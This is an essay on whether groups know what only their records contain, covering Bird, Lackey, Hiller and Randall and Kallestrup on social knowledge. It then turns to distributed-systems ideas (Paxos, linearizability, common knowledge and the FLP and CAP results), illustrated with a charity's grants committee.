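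Epstein admits that such cases need more work, and an example with records illustrates why. Suppose that the committee votes to pay "application 41" before anyone has opened the file. Which hall it has voted to pay depends on which folder a clerk numbered 41. The content of the group's attitude seems to depend on a record, but so does the content of the members' own attitudes, since Ines, Omar and Ruth each voted on application 41 too. Their attitudes are about the same hall as the group's, so the example doesn't count against MEMBERS ONLY. It would count against it only if the members had different fragments of the reference, as George and Martha do, and the archive determined what the fragments meant together.

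Even then, it would show that the group depends on the record, not that the record is part of the group. Experts on Kant don't become part of a couple who rely on them, and a register that determines which hall the committee means needn't become part of the committee.

The case of two like-minded committees, only one of which has a note about missing accounts, may be harder for MEMBERS ONLY to explain. Suppose that their past members also had the same thoughts, and that both archives held the note until one archive burned down. Then we can't explain the difference between the committees by what earlier members thought, as we could with the March and June votes. A defender has to say that neither committee believes anything about the accounts until somebody searches, or that the archive is part of how a committee is organized.

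The remaining argument on Epstein's list does concern parts. Some theorists study what he calls hybrids, such as ships, cities and laboratories, which consist of both people and equipment. If a hybrid has beliefs, they unsurprisingly depend on its equipment. Epstein sets the argument aside because it doesn't apply to groups made only of people. But he also thinks corporations are better understood as hybrids than as groups. On that view, espresso machines and ledgers can be parts of Starbucks without relying on the Otto example to show it.

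The agent that rejects the hall could then be the three people alone or the three people with their archive. Both make the same decisions, so they are hard to tell apart by watching what they do. After the search, the three people have all the information that explains their vote, but before it, only the group that includes the archive contained any trace of the missing accounts.

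## Whether a group knows what only its records contain

It isn't obvious whether the grants committee knew about the missing accounts before one of its members searched the archive. We can ask this without deciding whether the archive is part of the committee, because what a group knows might depend on a record outside the group.

In *When is There a Group that Knows?* (2014), Bird asks when a collection of people forms something more than the sum of its members, when such a group knows something, and whether "scientific knowledge" is a state of such a group. Bird bases much of the argument on two imaginary scientists.

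*Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited* (Kallestrup 2022) retells the story of Dr N, who works in a field that attracts little interest. A journal referees and publishes his paper, and a handful of people read it. Within a few years, Dr N has died, and the editor, referees and readers have all died or forgotten the paper. Professor O later searches the indexes for work she needs, finds the paper and cites it, and many scientists then read it. Dr Q is a recluse who establishes a result but dies without publishing it, leaving it among her papers.

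Bird holds that the scientific community knew Dr N's result all along, even in the years when nobody alive was aware of it, but never knew Dr Q's result, although Dr Q did. Povich, in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*, adds that Professor O's search isn't essential to the example, since on Bird's account it is enough that somebody could have found the paper. During those years nobody had either result in mind, and the only relevant difference was that Dr N's was in a library. If Bird is right, what a community knows doesn't supervene on what its living members think.

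Bird doesn't claim that a group knows whatever is on its shelves. The group must meet three conditions, which are meant to match what knowledge does for an individual:

1. It characteristically produces propositions, meaning claims that can be true or false.
2. It has mechanisms whose function is to make these claims more likely to be true.
3. The claims feed into the group's actions or its further thinking.

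Jennifer Lackey, Bird's main critic, reconstructs the full account as saying that a group that meets these conditions knows a claim if and only if the claim is true and the members who need the information can access it. Bird's own example is the community of semiconductor physicists, and Pharr explains how it fits in *Are Philosophers Functionally Integrated Enough to Socially Know?* (2025). The physicists publish articles, check them through peer review and by seeing whether computer chips based on them work, and use them to design new experiments and better chips. Pharr doubts that specialist communities in philosophy qualify, partly because philosophers mostly write alone and rarely combine their work into a collective result.

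The committee's minutes meet these conditions quite well. They record claims, members correct them before approving them, and later votes rely on them. A referee's letter that somebody filed without checking meets the conditions less well. Even if everything in the letter is true, the committee has done nothing to make that likely, so on Bird's account the archive may contain many truths that the committee doesn't know.

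### Lackey's objections

Lackey thinks that the community did not know Dr N's result while his paper lay forgotten. One of her arguments is about action:

1. If a group knows something, it is rational for the group, given its evidence, to act as if that thing is true.
2. A group does something only if at least one member does something that helps to cause it.
3. While the paper lay forgotten, no member was aware of the result.
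4. So if the community had acted as if the result were true, say by approving a drug that depended on it, it would have acted through people who had no idea of the result. It would have been right only by luck.
5. It isn't rational to act in a way that could be right only by luck.
6. So the community did not know the result.

Another argument concerns defeaters, which are beliefs or evidence that remove someone's justification for a belief. Suppose nearly all scientists come to believe that Dr N's result is false. They say so in lectures and approve drugs that would work only if it were false. The community now seems to believe the opposite of what it supposedly knows. If this belief defeats the knowledge, then members' beliefs can destroy social knowledge even though they aren't needed to sustain it, which Lackey finds arbitrary. Science would also have much less knowledge than we thought,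 because scientists' beliefs often conflict with something in print. But if the belief doesn't defeat the knowledge, the community can rationally believe one thing while knowing the opposite, and it's hard to see how standards of rationality apply to it at all.

Lackey prefers to say that the community was only in a position to know. If a friend's confession to a crime is in a sealed envelope on your desk, you could easily find out what your friend did, but you don't know it yet.

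### A finding that nobody has seen

A defender of Bird could answer the argument about action by describing a group that acts sensibly on information none of its members has. Lackey discusses such a case, adapted from one of Tollefsen's. The 47 members of the UN Population Commission each collect data and enter it into a computer. The computer calculates that the birth rate of Latinos in the United States is rising and automatically sends this finding to the *New York Times*, which reports it as the commission's view. No member has seen the finding.

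Lackey doubts that sending it was an action of the commission, any more than an automatic door acts when it opens. She then imagines that the members vote on whether to raise funding for programs for Latinos. They have no evidence of any increase, so they vote no. The commission's supposed knowledge makes no difference to what it does.

Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, accept that the vote would go this way, but think it shows only that the knowledge was inaccessible in that setting. Someone who knows an answer can still get it wrong when caught off guard. They suggest that the commission could decide in advance to vote for more funding if its computer finds that the rate is rising, and have an intern who never sees the data press the button that casts the vote. The finding would then lead to a sensible action without any member being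 aware of the finding.

Povich's reply is similar but starts from an ambiguity in Lackey's first premise. You act *on* what you know only if your knowledge helps produce the action. If the action fits what you know but has some other cause, you act merely *in accordance with* your knowledge. The premise is plausible only if it is about acting on knowledge. If the scientific community approves the drug while Dr N's paper is still unread, it acts merely in accordance with the result, and this would be irrational for an individual too.

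Povich then describes a community that does act on it. An automated system checks old publications for signs of reliability, such as statistical power and effect size. It finds Dr N's paper and passes the result to another system that the community trusts, which recommends developing a drug. A scientist clicks "approve" without ever hearing of Dr N. This case satisfies the principle that groups act through their members, whereas Povich suspects that the automatic message to the newspaper does not.

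Such automation may be close to how science already works. According to Ross's review of Bird's *Knowing Science*, Bird holds that evidence in science today seldom includes reports of what anyone perceived, because so much of it comes from instruments and automated analysis.

These replies show that a group can act rationally on a finding that no member is aware of. But the members still have relevant knowledge. The scientist who clicks "approve" knows that the system is reliable and that it recommends the drug, and Hiller and Randall accept that the commission's members know what will follow *if* the rate is rising. Lackey could say that the group is rational because of what these people know. The replies also support the Dr N case less than the commission case. In Bird's original story no machine was reading old journals, so the forgotten paper couldn't influence anything until Professor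 O read it, and by then an individual knew the result.

Povich has two answers to the argument about defeaters. One uses Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief loses its justification if another reliable method available to the believer would have led to a different belief. Searching old journals is such a method, and for the community it would be "social introspection", like a person searching her memory. So the widespread belief that Dr N was wrong loses its justification, and the community keeps its knowledge. If other papers misleadingly supported the opposite view, Povich accepts that the two might cancel out. The other answer is that we can do without defeaters and say that the community breaks a simpler rule, which is not to believe what you don't know.

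Hiller and Randall are largely unpersuaded by the asymmetry. They argue that people's minds did contribute to the knowledge, because Dr N wrote the paper. If the account implies that science contains less knowledge than we thought, they welcome that conclusion.

Povich objects that the sealed-envelope comparison begs the question, because someone with an unopened letter has never known what it contains. A better comparison would be a memory that somebody isn't currently recalling. But this assumes that the community learned the result when the journal published it, and Lackey could equally say that this begs the question. To choose between the two comparisons, we need an account of when a group has taken in information rather than merely having it available.

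### Structure instead of access

In another of Lackey's cases, three Chicago police officers each know one fact. Officer A knows that a seven-year-old called Jimmy Smith is missing. Officer B, a neighbor, knows that Jimmy was wearing a Frida Kahlo T-shirt that morning. Officer C has seen a boy of about that age, in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt, walking through a park with a man. Together these facts make it likely that the boy in the park was Jimmy, and any of the officers could have worked this out by asking the other two. If access is enough for knowledge, the police department knew where Jimmy was, which seems wrong.

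Hiller and Randall agree, and conclude that having access to information is not enough for a group to know it. A group knows something only if its structure is set up to gather information of that type and is working properly. The department had no way to combine the three reports. It *should* have known, and an auditor could tell it how to change its procedures.

They then alter the case so that officers have to send their reports to a central computer, which combines them, turns on a light and prints a page about where Jimmy probably is. The mayor happens to call, and a clerk hands over the page without looking at it. Hiller and Randall hold that the department knows where Jimmy probably is, although none of its members does. If the computer breaks down without anyone noticing, every officer's mind is the same as if it had worked, but the department doesn't know. This is a cleaner challenge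 to supervenience than Dr N's paper, because the officers' pasts can also be the same and the only difference is a fault in the computer.

Hiller and Randall don't think access is necessary either. In their example, a thousand people want to know the first million digits of pi without relying on a computer, so each memorizes a different block of a thousand digits, and they write their names on a sheet of paper in the order of their blocks. Hiller and Randall think we can say that this Pi Society knows the million digits, although no human memory could hold them all. If the sheet burns, the society loses this knowledge at once, whether or not anyone notices the fire. Bird had already moved in this direction in 2010, writing that what matters is whether knowledge can play a role in the group's decisions, and that accessibility is only the usual means to this.

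The group's purpose also matters, so two groups with similar members and equally accessible records could differ in whether they know what the records contain. A police archive might contain an old clue that is just as easy to find as Dr N's paper. But if officers open the archive only when some special need arises, Hiller and Randall would not count the clue as something the department knows. Scientists publish in journals and maintain indexes so that later researchers can find old results, so the scientific community may know what is in a forgotten paper. Hiller and Randall don't extend this to everything in print, since some theories may need the active agreement of living scientists.

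The same idea explains why a member's knowledge doesn't automatically belong to the group. If a basketball team and a chess club have the same members, the team still doesn't know any chess openings. *Knowledge-Qua in Groups* (Kallestrup) also addresses objections to the view that members' knowledge is enough for group knowledge, and develops a notion of knowing something in one's role as a member. Dr Q's case is simpler, because nobody else had a chance to use the result.

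### Kallestrup's criticism

Kallestrup accepts that groups can know things their members don't. In one example, a physicist proves *p* and a mathematician proves that *p* implies *q*. They have arranged for an assistant to publish a prewritten paper concluding *q* once both proofs arrive. Neither knows that the other has succeeded, but Kallestrup says that the team knows *q*. But he insists that a group's knowledge always supervenes on its members' states, processes and relations, and that records that aren't integrated into anyone's thinking don't count toward it.

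Kallestrup's objection to Bird relies on a distinction between having a belief and being disposed to form one. Someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is in France. She has no belief about how many tiles are on her kitchen floor, although she would form one if she counted them. Kallestrup thinks that knowledge requires a belief that is already stored and ready for use. On his view, the scientific community was only disposed to believe Dr N's result, as the sleeper is disposed to form a belief about her tiles. He points out that if the library had burned down, the community's supposed knowledge would have vanished without any change in its members. By contrast, the research team would still know *q* if the journal deleted its website.

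The fire shows how much the supposed knowledge depends on a record, but not that it isn't knowledge. People also lose knowledge when a brain injury damages the place where it is stored. Kallestrup's conclusion depends on the assumption that a group can store its beliefs only in people, which Bird denies. The research team is also a less secure example than it looks. If the website disappears, one author remembers a proof of *p* and the other remembers a proof that *p* implies *q*, so they have to talk before either can conclude *q*.

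Hiller and Randall (2023), in *Pluralism About Group Knowledge*, answer by dividing stored beliefs into two kinds. A *dormant* belief is one that the believer once acquired and can still retrieve, even if retrieval takes effort. A person can struggle to remember a name she knows, and a group still believes what is in its archive when a network failure takes the archive offline. A *tacit* belief is one that the believer has never considered but could infer very easily. If mathematicians need three years to prove a theorem from things they already believe, they didn't believe the theorem in the first week. On this account, Dr N's result can be a dormant belief of the community, but the original police department had no belief about where Jimmy was, despite what the three officers knew.

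Kallestrup next objects that this would credit groups with far too much knowledge. He imagines a Wikipedia Society whose purpose is to amass as much information from Wikipedia as it can, using suitable devices. Because the society has the right structure and works, it seems to know everything on Wikipedia, which Kallestrup calls an "epistemic explosion".

In *Group Dispositional Belief, Information Possession, and "Epistemic Explosion"* (2023), Hiller and Randall respond by also requiring that the group possess the information, either in its members' memories or in its own archives and devices, or that the information follow from what the group possesses in a way easily apparent to it. On their view, a society that relies on an internet connection doesn't know Wikipedia's contents, because it doesn't possess them, but a society that has downloaded them all onto its own computer does. Kallestrup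 denies that even the society with the download knows all this.

Hiller and Randall admit that their new condition fits badly with functionalism, which they also accept. If both societies can look up the same facts equally quickly, it is hard to see why the computer's location should matter. They consider giving up functionalism, or accepting that both societies know everything on Wikipedia. But they prefer to say that the online society is part of a larger group, made up of Wikipedia's contributors, editors and readers with their computers, and that this larger group has the knowledge. Similarly, they say that Otto alone doesn't know the museum's address, but that he and his notebook form a one-person group that does.

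This seems to shift the difficulty to what counts as possession. Suppose the grants committee moves its archive from a computer in its office to a company that it pays for storage. The members search it as before and find the same lines. If possession means owning the machine or keeping it on the premises, the committee forgot fifteen years of decisions when it moved the archive. It would be more natural to say that the committee still possesses the archive because it decides what goes in, relies on what comes out, and can expect the records to be there next month. But then the computer's location matters only as evidence of control and reliability, and an online society with a dependable connection to a fixed copy of Wikipedia would come close to possessing that copy.

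### Fish oil and a bank's employees

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*. People with Raynaud's syndrome have attacks, often triggered by cold, that cut off the blood supply to their fingers and toes. One set of medical articles linked the condition to thick blood, platelets that clump too readily and blood vessels that narrow too much. Another set reported that fish oil improved all of these. The two sets did not cite each other, and Swanson found no published suggestion that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

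On almost any of these accounts, medical science in 1985 did not know that fish oil might help. Bird's conditions require knowledge to be an output of the scientific community, and the suggestion wasn't one yet. As with the three officers, nothing was in place to combine the two literatures, so Hiller and Randall can say that the community lacked the belief. It wasn't even a tacit belief, because although the inference is easy for someone who has both sets of articles, hardly anyone had a reason to bring them together. The case counts against the simpler idea that science knows whatever follows from its publications. Logicians call what follows from everything a group's members know "distributed knowledge", but a group can have it without anyone combining what the members know.

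The link Swanson found was also only a hypothesis. In 1989 a small controlled trial found that fish oil delayed attacks in people who had Raynaud's on its own, but not in those who had it as a result of another disease. So a perfect search of the literature in 1985 would have given doctors a good reason to run a trial, but they still wouldn't have known how it would turn out.

American law came closer to treating a group as knowing everything its members know in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report any cash withdrawal of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than this by handing a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees", so if different employees knew different parts of the reporting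 requirement, the bank knew them all. The jury convicted the bank, and the appeals court upheld the instruction. It reasoned that corporations divide knowledge into compartments, and that a bank shouldn't be able to plead ignorance because no single employee knew all the parts.

Taken literally, the judge's rule would also mean that the Chicago police knew all three facts about Jimmy. That may be acceptable, but it doesn't follow that they had drawn the conclusion. Hiller and Randall's distinction between knowing and being at fault for not knowing suits the bank better. A bank with a duty to report large withdrawals needs some way to bring the tellers' observations together with the rules, and if it has none, that failure is a good reason to punish it without pretending that it knew. Blurring the distinction serves a legal purpose, since a company could otherwise protect itself by keeping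 its employees ignorant of each other's work.

The case is also weaker evidence for adding up employees' knowledge than the judge's words suggest. The bank was guilty only if it broke the law willfully, and the jury could find willfulness from one employee's state of mind or from the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties. Some lawyers have argued that the bank was really guilty of ignoring the obvious. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a federal appeals court rejected a jury instruction that allowed a company's guilty knowledge to be built from innocent pieces of knowledge held by different employees.

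### What search changes

Reading all 180 sets of the committee's minutes would take thirty hours at ten minutes a set, but a search for the hall's name takes seconds to bring up the line about the missing accounts.

Bird's requirement that information be accessible doesn't settle whether thirty hours is too long. Hiller and Randall let dormant beliefs take effort to retrieve, so they can't say that the line is unknown just because finding it is slow. On their account, whether the committee makes a practice of looking matters more than how long a search takes. If a member reads all the old minutes every winter and lists the halls that failed to account for their grants, the committee knows about this one even without a search tool. The committee doesn't know if nobody ever uses the tool, however fast it is. Fast search matters mainly because people will make a habit of something that takes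 seconds but not of something that takes thirty hours.

The time available also depends on the decision. A historian can spend a week in the archive, but police looking for a missing child can't wait that long. Whether a record can be found also depends on what people search for. Searching for the hall's name brings up the line about its accounts, but searching for "missing accounts" may not, if the secretary in year four wrote "no return received". A committee could therefore know that this hall had a bad record, in the sense that the fact would come up whenever the hall applied, and be unable to say how many halls had done the same thing. Professor O found Dr N's paper because it was indexed under a heading she had reason to try. If a clerk had indexed it under the wrong subject, it would have been hardly more use to the community than the papers in Dr Q's house, even though every major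 library had a copy.

This suggests that whether a group knows what is in its records is partly a matter of degree. It depends on how likely the record is to inform a decision it bears on. If the committee's members search for every applicant's name before they vote, it is reasonable to say that the committee knew about the missing accounts before anyone typed the hall's name in year fifteen. If one of them searched on a whim, the committee was lucky, and until then its record was closer to Lackey's sealed envelope.

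## How a shared log lets many act as one

A group can record every decision and still behave like several groups if its members work from copies of the record that differ. Similarly, a bank keeps its accounts on several machines in case one breaks, and those machines should never show a customer different balances. Computer scientists have worked out how to make several machines behave as one, and a standard method relies on a log.

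### Same start, same rules, same log

Suppose the charity now has five offices, and a clerk in each keeps a full copy of the accounts. The fund starts with £10,000. The clerks all follow the same rule, approving a request if the fund can cover it and refusing it otherwise. Requests for £7,000 and £4,000 come in. A clerk who takes the £7,000 request first will approve it, refuse the other and have £3,000 left. A clerk who takes the £4,000 request first will approve only that one and have £6,000 left. The order affects the result, as it did with the committee's votes on the roof. The clerks can keep their accounts identical without discussing the balance, as long as they agree on one numbered list of requests and work through it in order.

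This method is *state machine replication*. Lamport (1998), in *The Part-Time Parliament*, defines a state machine by its possible states, the commands it accepts, its possible responses, and a function f:

f(command, state) = (response, new state)

Because f is a function, the same command in the same state always has the same effect. The copies start in the same state, so they are also in the same state after each command in the log. A copy can fall behind, but then it is in a state that the others were in earlier.

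Lampson's *How to Build a Highly Available System Using Consensus* credits Lamport with showing that this is a general way to build a system that stays available, provided the copies can agree on each input. The main difficulty is getting every copy to hold the same log.

### A parliament whose members wander off

Lamport presents a solution as a fictional archaeological account of the Greek island of Paxos. Its legislators come and go, and none will stay in the chamber to act as secretary, so each carries a ledger and records the numbered decrees in indelible ink. Messengers never garble a message, but they may deliver it twice, six months late or not at all. One group could pass a decree 37 that bans painting on temple walls and then leave, and another group could come in and pass a decree 37 that guarantees artistic freedom. Lamport therefore requires that no two ledgers have different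 entries under the same number, although a ledger may have gaps.

The legislators in Lamport's paper represent computers, and a legislator leaving the chamber represents a computer breaking down. According to lecture notes from Harvard, Brian Oki and Barbara Liskov published a method with an almost identical core ten years before Lamport's paper.

The charity's five clerks could use the same method. Suppose entry 37 is blank, and one clerk, Anna, wants it to approve a grant for a roof, while another, Dev, wants it to close the fund until spring. The obvious rule is that an entry passes when three clerks vote for it, and each clerk votes only once per entry. With only five clerks, any two groups of three share at least one member, so both proposals could pass only if someone broke the rule by voting twice.

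This rule is safe, but the clerks can get stuck. If Carla is away, Anna and Ben may vote for the roof while Dev and Ewa vote for closure. Nobody may vote again, so entry 37 stays blank until Carla returns, which may be never. The clerks therefore need to be able to hold further ballots on the same entry. But once they can vote again, the overlap no longer protects them, since Carla could vote for the roof on Monday and for closure on Tuesday. Lamport's protocol adds several rules:

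1. Every ballot has its own number, and a later ballot normally has a higher one.
2. Whoever runs a ballot first asks a majority of the clerks how they last voted on this entry.
3. If any of them has voted before, the new ballot must repeat the proposal from the highest-numbered ballot in which one of them voted.
4. A clerk who answers the question also promises not to vote in any ballot with a lower number.
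5. The ballot succeeds only if every clerk in that majority votes for the proposal.
6. Clerks keep their votes and promises in writing, so they still have them after an absence.

Suppose Anna runs ballot 1 with Ben and Carla, and all three vote for the roof. Anna writes the grant in her ledger and goes on holiday before telling anyone that it passed. Dev then runs ballot 2 with Carla and Ewa. None of them knows that entry 37 is already settled, but Carla reports her vote for the roof, so Dev has to propose the roof too, and closure has to wait until entry 38.

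If Carla had not yet voted when Dev asked, her promise would have stopped her from voting in ballot 1. That ballot would then have failed, and Dev could have proposed closure. If Carla had voted for the roof proposal but Ben had not, Dev would still have to repeat it, even though it had never passed. The rules are this cautious because, while Anna and Ben are away, Dev can't tell whether the proposal passed.

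These rules prevent contradictory entries, but they don't ensure that anything gets entered. If Anna and Dev keep starting new ballots with higher numbers, they can block each other forever. Lamport's parliament has a president run the ballots to avoid this. If two people both think they are president, they can slow progress but can't cause a contradiction. Progress also requires a majority to stay in the chamber long enough and messages to arrive promptly. The Paxons at first chose as president the legislator whose name came last in the alphabet. Parliament stopped when a slow writer who met that rule returned from six months' vacation and had to copy out everything he had missed.

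The protocol ensures that the ledgers match each other, but not that the decrees in them are mutually consistent. Paxon legislators will pass any decree that anyone proposes. Five ledgers could all record that the hall would close without the repair, that the estimate is sound, and that the charity won't pay. State machine replication doesn't solve the discursive dilemma, because it would copy the contradiction to every office.

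The parliament can also outlive its members. When one elder retired, he gave his ledger to his son, and the change made no difference to the other legislators. Later the Paxons changed the membership by decree. This was circular, because passing a decree required a majority of the members, and decrees now determined who the members were. They solved this by letting the law as of decree *n* − 3 determine who could vote on decree *n*. Then a scribe's error turned a decree honoring drowned sailors into one that made them the only members. After that, no decree could pass, including any to correct the mistake.

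### Looking like one machine

Legislators whose ledgers never contradict each other can still give outsiders inconsistent answers. In Lamport's story, a farmer gets Parliament to pass decree 77, which permits the sale of black goats. A merchant then asks a legislator whose ledger ends at decree 76, and he tells her the sale is illegal. His ledger has no false entries, but a single secretary keeping one book would have seen decree 77 and told her the sale was legal.

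Herlihy and Wing (1990), in *Linearizability*, give an exact test for this. Every operation, such as adding an entry or asking for the balance, begins with a request and ends with a response. One operation comes before another if its response arrives before the other's request goes out. Otherwise the two overlap. A history of operations is *linearizable* if we can arrange them in a single sequence such that:

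- each response is the one that a single machine would have given if it had handled the operations one at a time in that sequence;
- whenever one operation really came before another, it also comes first in the sequence.

If a request has no response yet, we may treat it either as having taken effect or as not having done so.

Suppose Anna asks at 10:00 to enter a grant, and the system confirms it at 10:02. If the treasurer asks Ewa at 10:05 and hears that there is no such grant, the history isn't linearizable. If he asks at 10:01 and gets the same answer, the history is linearizable, because we can place his question just before the grant. But if he hears at 10:01 that the grant exists, nobody who asks after that may hear that it doesn't, unless someone has cancelled it.

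The Paxons solved this by recording questions in the log too. To find out the olive tax, a citizen had Parliament pass a numbered decree saying that he was reading the law. He then read any ledger that was complete up to that number. This worked but soon became too cumbersome, so they settled for weaker guarantees.

Herlihy and Wing also prove that a system is linearizable if and only if each object in it is. The charity could have one set of clerks keep its accounts and another keep its membership list, and if both records were linearizable, the combined system would be too. This property, which not every test of correctness has, helps engineers build large systems from parts.

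### What everyone knows that everyone knows

Linearizability is about what outsiders see. The clerks may also need to know things about each other before they act. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, ascribe knowledge to processors in a thin sense that doesn't require any awareness. A processor knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible situation in which the processor would have the same view, for example the same history of messages. They then define several kinds of knowledge for a group:

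- The group has *distributed knowledge* of whatever follows from everything its members know, as the three Chicago police officers had about Jimmy.
- *Everyone knows* a fact if each member knows it. We can repeat this, so that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.
- The group has *common knowledge* of a fact if every one of these repetitions holds, without end.

Common knowledge is at the other extreme from distributed knowledge, and it can matter even when everyone already knows the fact. Suppose Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father says in front of them that at least one of them is muddy, then asks each child whether they can prove they are muddy. Both say no. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and known that he was muddy, so she must be muddy. Both children already knew that somebody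 was muddy, but Alice didn't know that Bob knew, so it wouldn't have helped if their father had told each of them secretly.

Halpern and Moses observe that all these levels coincide for processors whose knowledge is based on the contents of a shared memory. The levels can differ for the grants committee, because its members read the minutes at different times and know many things that aren't in them.

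Separate machines or people have to send messages, which makes common knowledge very hard to get. In the *coordinated attack problem*, two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. Their generals, A and B, can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. A sends "attack at dawn", and the message arrives. But A doesn't know that it arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. Now B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A wouldn't know whether that message arrived.

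No number of messages can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some plan did guarantee one, and take the smallest number of delivered messages after which the generals attack. This number can't be zero, since they have no plan to attack without communicating. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so this general would also attack if it had been lost. The plan guarantees that they attack together, so the other general would attack too. The generals would therefore attack after one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest.

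Halpern and Moses show that the generals can attack under such a plan only if they have common knowledge that they are attacking. They also prove that when any message may get lost, sending messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them. A weaker plan, which requires only that the other general attack eventually, is also impossible. If the messengers are reliable enough, though, the generals can have a plan that very probably works.

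Even perfectly reliable messengers can't create common knowledge if their timing is uncertain. Suppose every message arrives either at once or after exactly one second. The sender has to wait a second to be sure that the receiver has it. The receiver doesn't know whether the message took a second, so she has to wait another second to be sure that the sender is sure. Each new round of "he knows that she knows" takes another second, and common knowledge requires infinitely many rounds. Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, even people in a room can't acquire common knowledge of anything new, because they don't all take in a remark at exactly the same instant.

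If walking together required common knowledge in this strict sense, hardly anyone would ever have done it, which would be awkward for Gilbert's account. Such accounts are better read as requiring something weaker, such as Bratman's condition that intentions should be largely in the open. Another response is to define common knowledge differently. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) defines it for changing situations in which the traditional kind doesn't arise.

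### How close a public log comes

A log that everyone can read seems to be the nearest thing to a father speaking in front of all his children. Halpern and Pass (2017), in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of the Blockchain Protocol*, work out how near it comes in the case of blockchains, the public ledgers behind Bitcoin. Each participant has a copy, participants come and go, and some of them may cheat. Two properties matter:

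- *Consistency*: if an honest participant's copy contains an entry that isn't among the last T, every honest participant's copy will agree with it up to that entry from then on.
- *Growth*: if an honest participant's copy has N entries now, every honest participant's copy will have at least N entries within a time Δ.

Besides being consistent, the participants' copies of the ledger must keep growing. Suppose a signed contract is far enough back in Anna's copy to count as settled. Dev has it too, but it may be among his most recent entries, which could still change. If his copy stops growing, he can never treat the contract as settled, so he will never know that Anna does. With both properties, the honest participants get something close to common knowledge. Within Δ, they will all know from then on that the contract is in the ledger. By then they will also know that within Δ they will all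 know this from then on, and so on without end. This includes honest people who join later.

Such knowledge is enough for people to act within a short time of each other, but not at the same instant. Halpern and Pass imagine two parties who both gain if they sign a contract soon after some event, but a party that signs alone is ruined. If they have until 2Δ after the event first reaches the settled part of the ledger, each party can safely sign when it sees the event there. If the signatures must also appear in the ledger by the deadline, the parties also need to know that new entries are added promptly. Actual blockchain protocols provide all this only with high probability and, roughly, only if most participants are honest.

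A shared clock can supply the common knowledge that is still missing. If a contract takes effect at noon, the lawyers must have all the signatures by 11:30, and everyone knows that the lawyers' messages arrive within five minutes, then at noon it is common knowledge that the contract is in force. Halpern and Pass assume that everyone's clocks agree exactly.

The minute book has no such clock, but a charity could require every member to read new minutes within a week of their being posted. If all members follow the rule and rely on each other to follow it, each decision becomes delayed common knowledge, with Δ equal to a week. New members can come to share this knowledge by reading the earlier volumes. If members are only able to read the minutes, and not required to, they can't count on each other having done so.

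### When someone stops answering

The clerks' protocol did not guarantee how soon a decision would be reached. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) shows that under certain conditions no protocol can guarantee a decision at all. The machines only have to agree on yes or no, every message eventually arrives exactly once, and at most one machine ever stops. But there are no clocks, there is no limit on how long a message or a machine may take, and no machine can tell whether another has stopped or is just slow. Under these conditions, any protocol that can produce either answer and never produces contradictory decisions might run forever without reaching one.

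The first step of the proof is to show that both answers are still possible from some starting point. Suppose the clerks' opening preferences always fixed the answer. If we change the preferences one clerk at a time, from a set that leads to "no" to a set that leads to "yes", one clerk's change, say Ewa's, must flip the answer. But if Ewa stops before doing anything, the other four must still reach an answer, and they can't tell what she preferred. Their answer will be the same either way, which is a contradiction.

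The next step of the proof is to show that any waiting message can arrive, perhaps after some others, with both answers still possible. Otherwise the outcome would depend on what a single clerk did at one moment, and if she went silent just then, the others would have to decide without knowing what she had done. Repeating this step gives an endless run in which every message arrives and nobody decides. This can happen even if no clerk breaks down, because the clerks have to allow for the possibility that one might.

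Fischer and colleagues say that their result doesn't rule out practical solutions. A protocol can use clocks, or reach a decision with probability 1 instead of with certainty. It needs neither if a majority of clerks is present and all the missing ones are absent from the start, so the difficulty comes from clerks who may disappear partway through. Lamport's parliament keeps its ledgers consistent but doesn't guarantee a decision.

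A cut in communication forces a different choice, between consistency and availability. Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved this conjecture by the computer scientist Eric Brewer in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (2002). In their paper, a system is consistent if it is linearizable, and available if every working machine that receives a request responds to it. Suppose a flood cuts Dev and Ewa off from the other three clerks. Anna's side enters a grant, and the treasurer then asks Ewa about it. Ewa has only two options. She can answer from her own copy, which would give an answer that a single machine would not have given, or she can wait until the lines are back, which would make the system unavailable.

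Notes from the University of Washington warn that people often take this as advice to pick any two of consistency, availability and tolerance of cuts, and that the theorem is much narrower than it sounds. The five clerks do face a real choice, though. Anna, Ben and Carla are a majority and can carry on, while Dev and Ewa help to keep the charity's decisions unified by waiting. If both sides kept making grants, there would in effect be two charities until the water went down.

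The Paxons had this problem with officials. Parliament replaced a cheese inspector who was too strict, but he didn't hear about it at once, so for a while two inspectors made conflicting decisions. After that, Parliament appointed inspectors only for short fixed terms, so an inspector's authority ended on a known date even if no message could reach him. He needed only a way to tell the time. Each inspector waited fifteen minutes before starting, because his reading of the sun might be off by that much.

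### People are not copies

All of this depends on f being a function. The clerks' rule about the balance is one, so identical ledgers lead to identical decisions. But suppose entry 50 is an instruction to favor halls that matter to their villages. Anna may take this to mean halls with many users, and Dev halls in villages with no pub. They then make different grants, even though their ledgers and rules match word for word. A clerk may also understand an entry but ignore it because the applicant is her cousin.

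Lamport's protocol doesn't protect against dishonesty. A clerk who told Anna one thing and Dev another could leave them with different ledgers and no reason to suspect it. The Paxons apparently dealt with such damage by passing all their laws again every six months, so that differing ledgers would match again. Similarly, if a charity rereads its policies aloud every year, Anna and Dev may discover that they interpret entry 50 differently. Organizations can also leave less room for interpretation. The treasurer who pays if and only if the minutes show an approval is almost a state machine for that part of the job.

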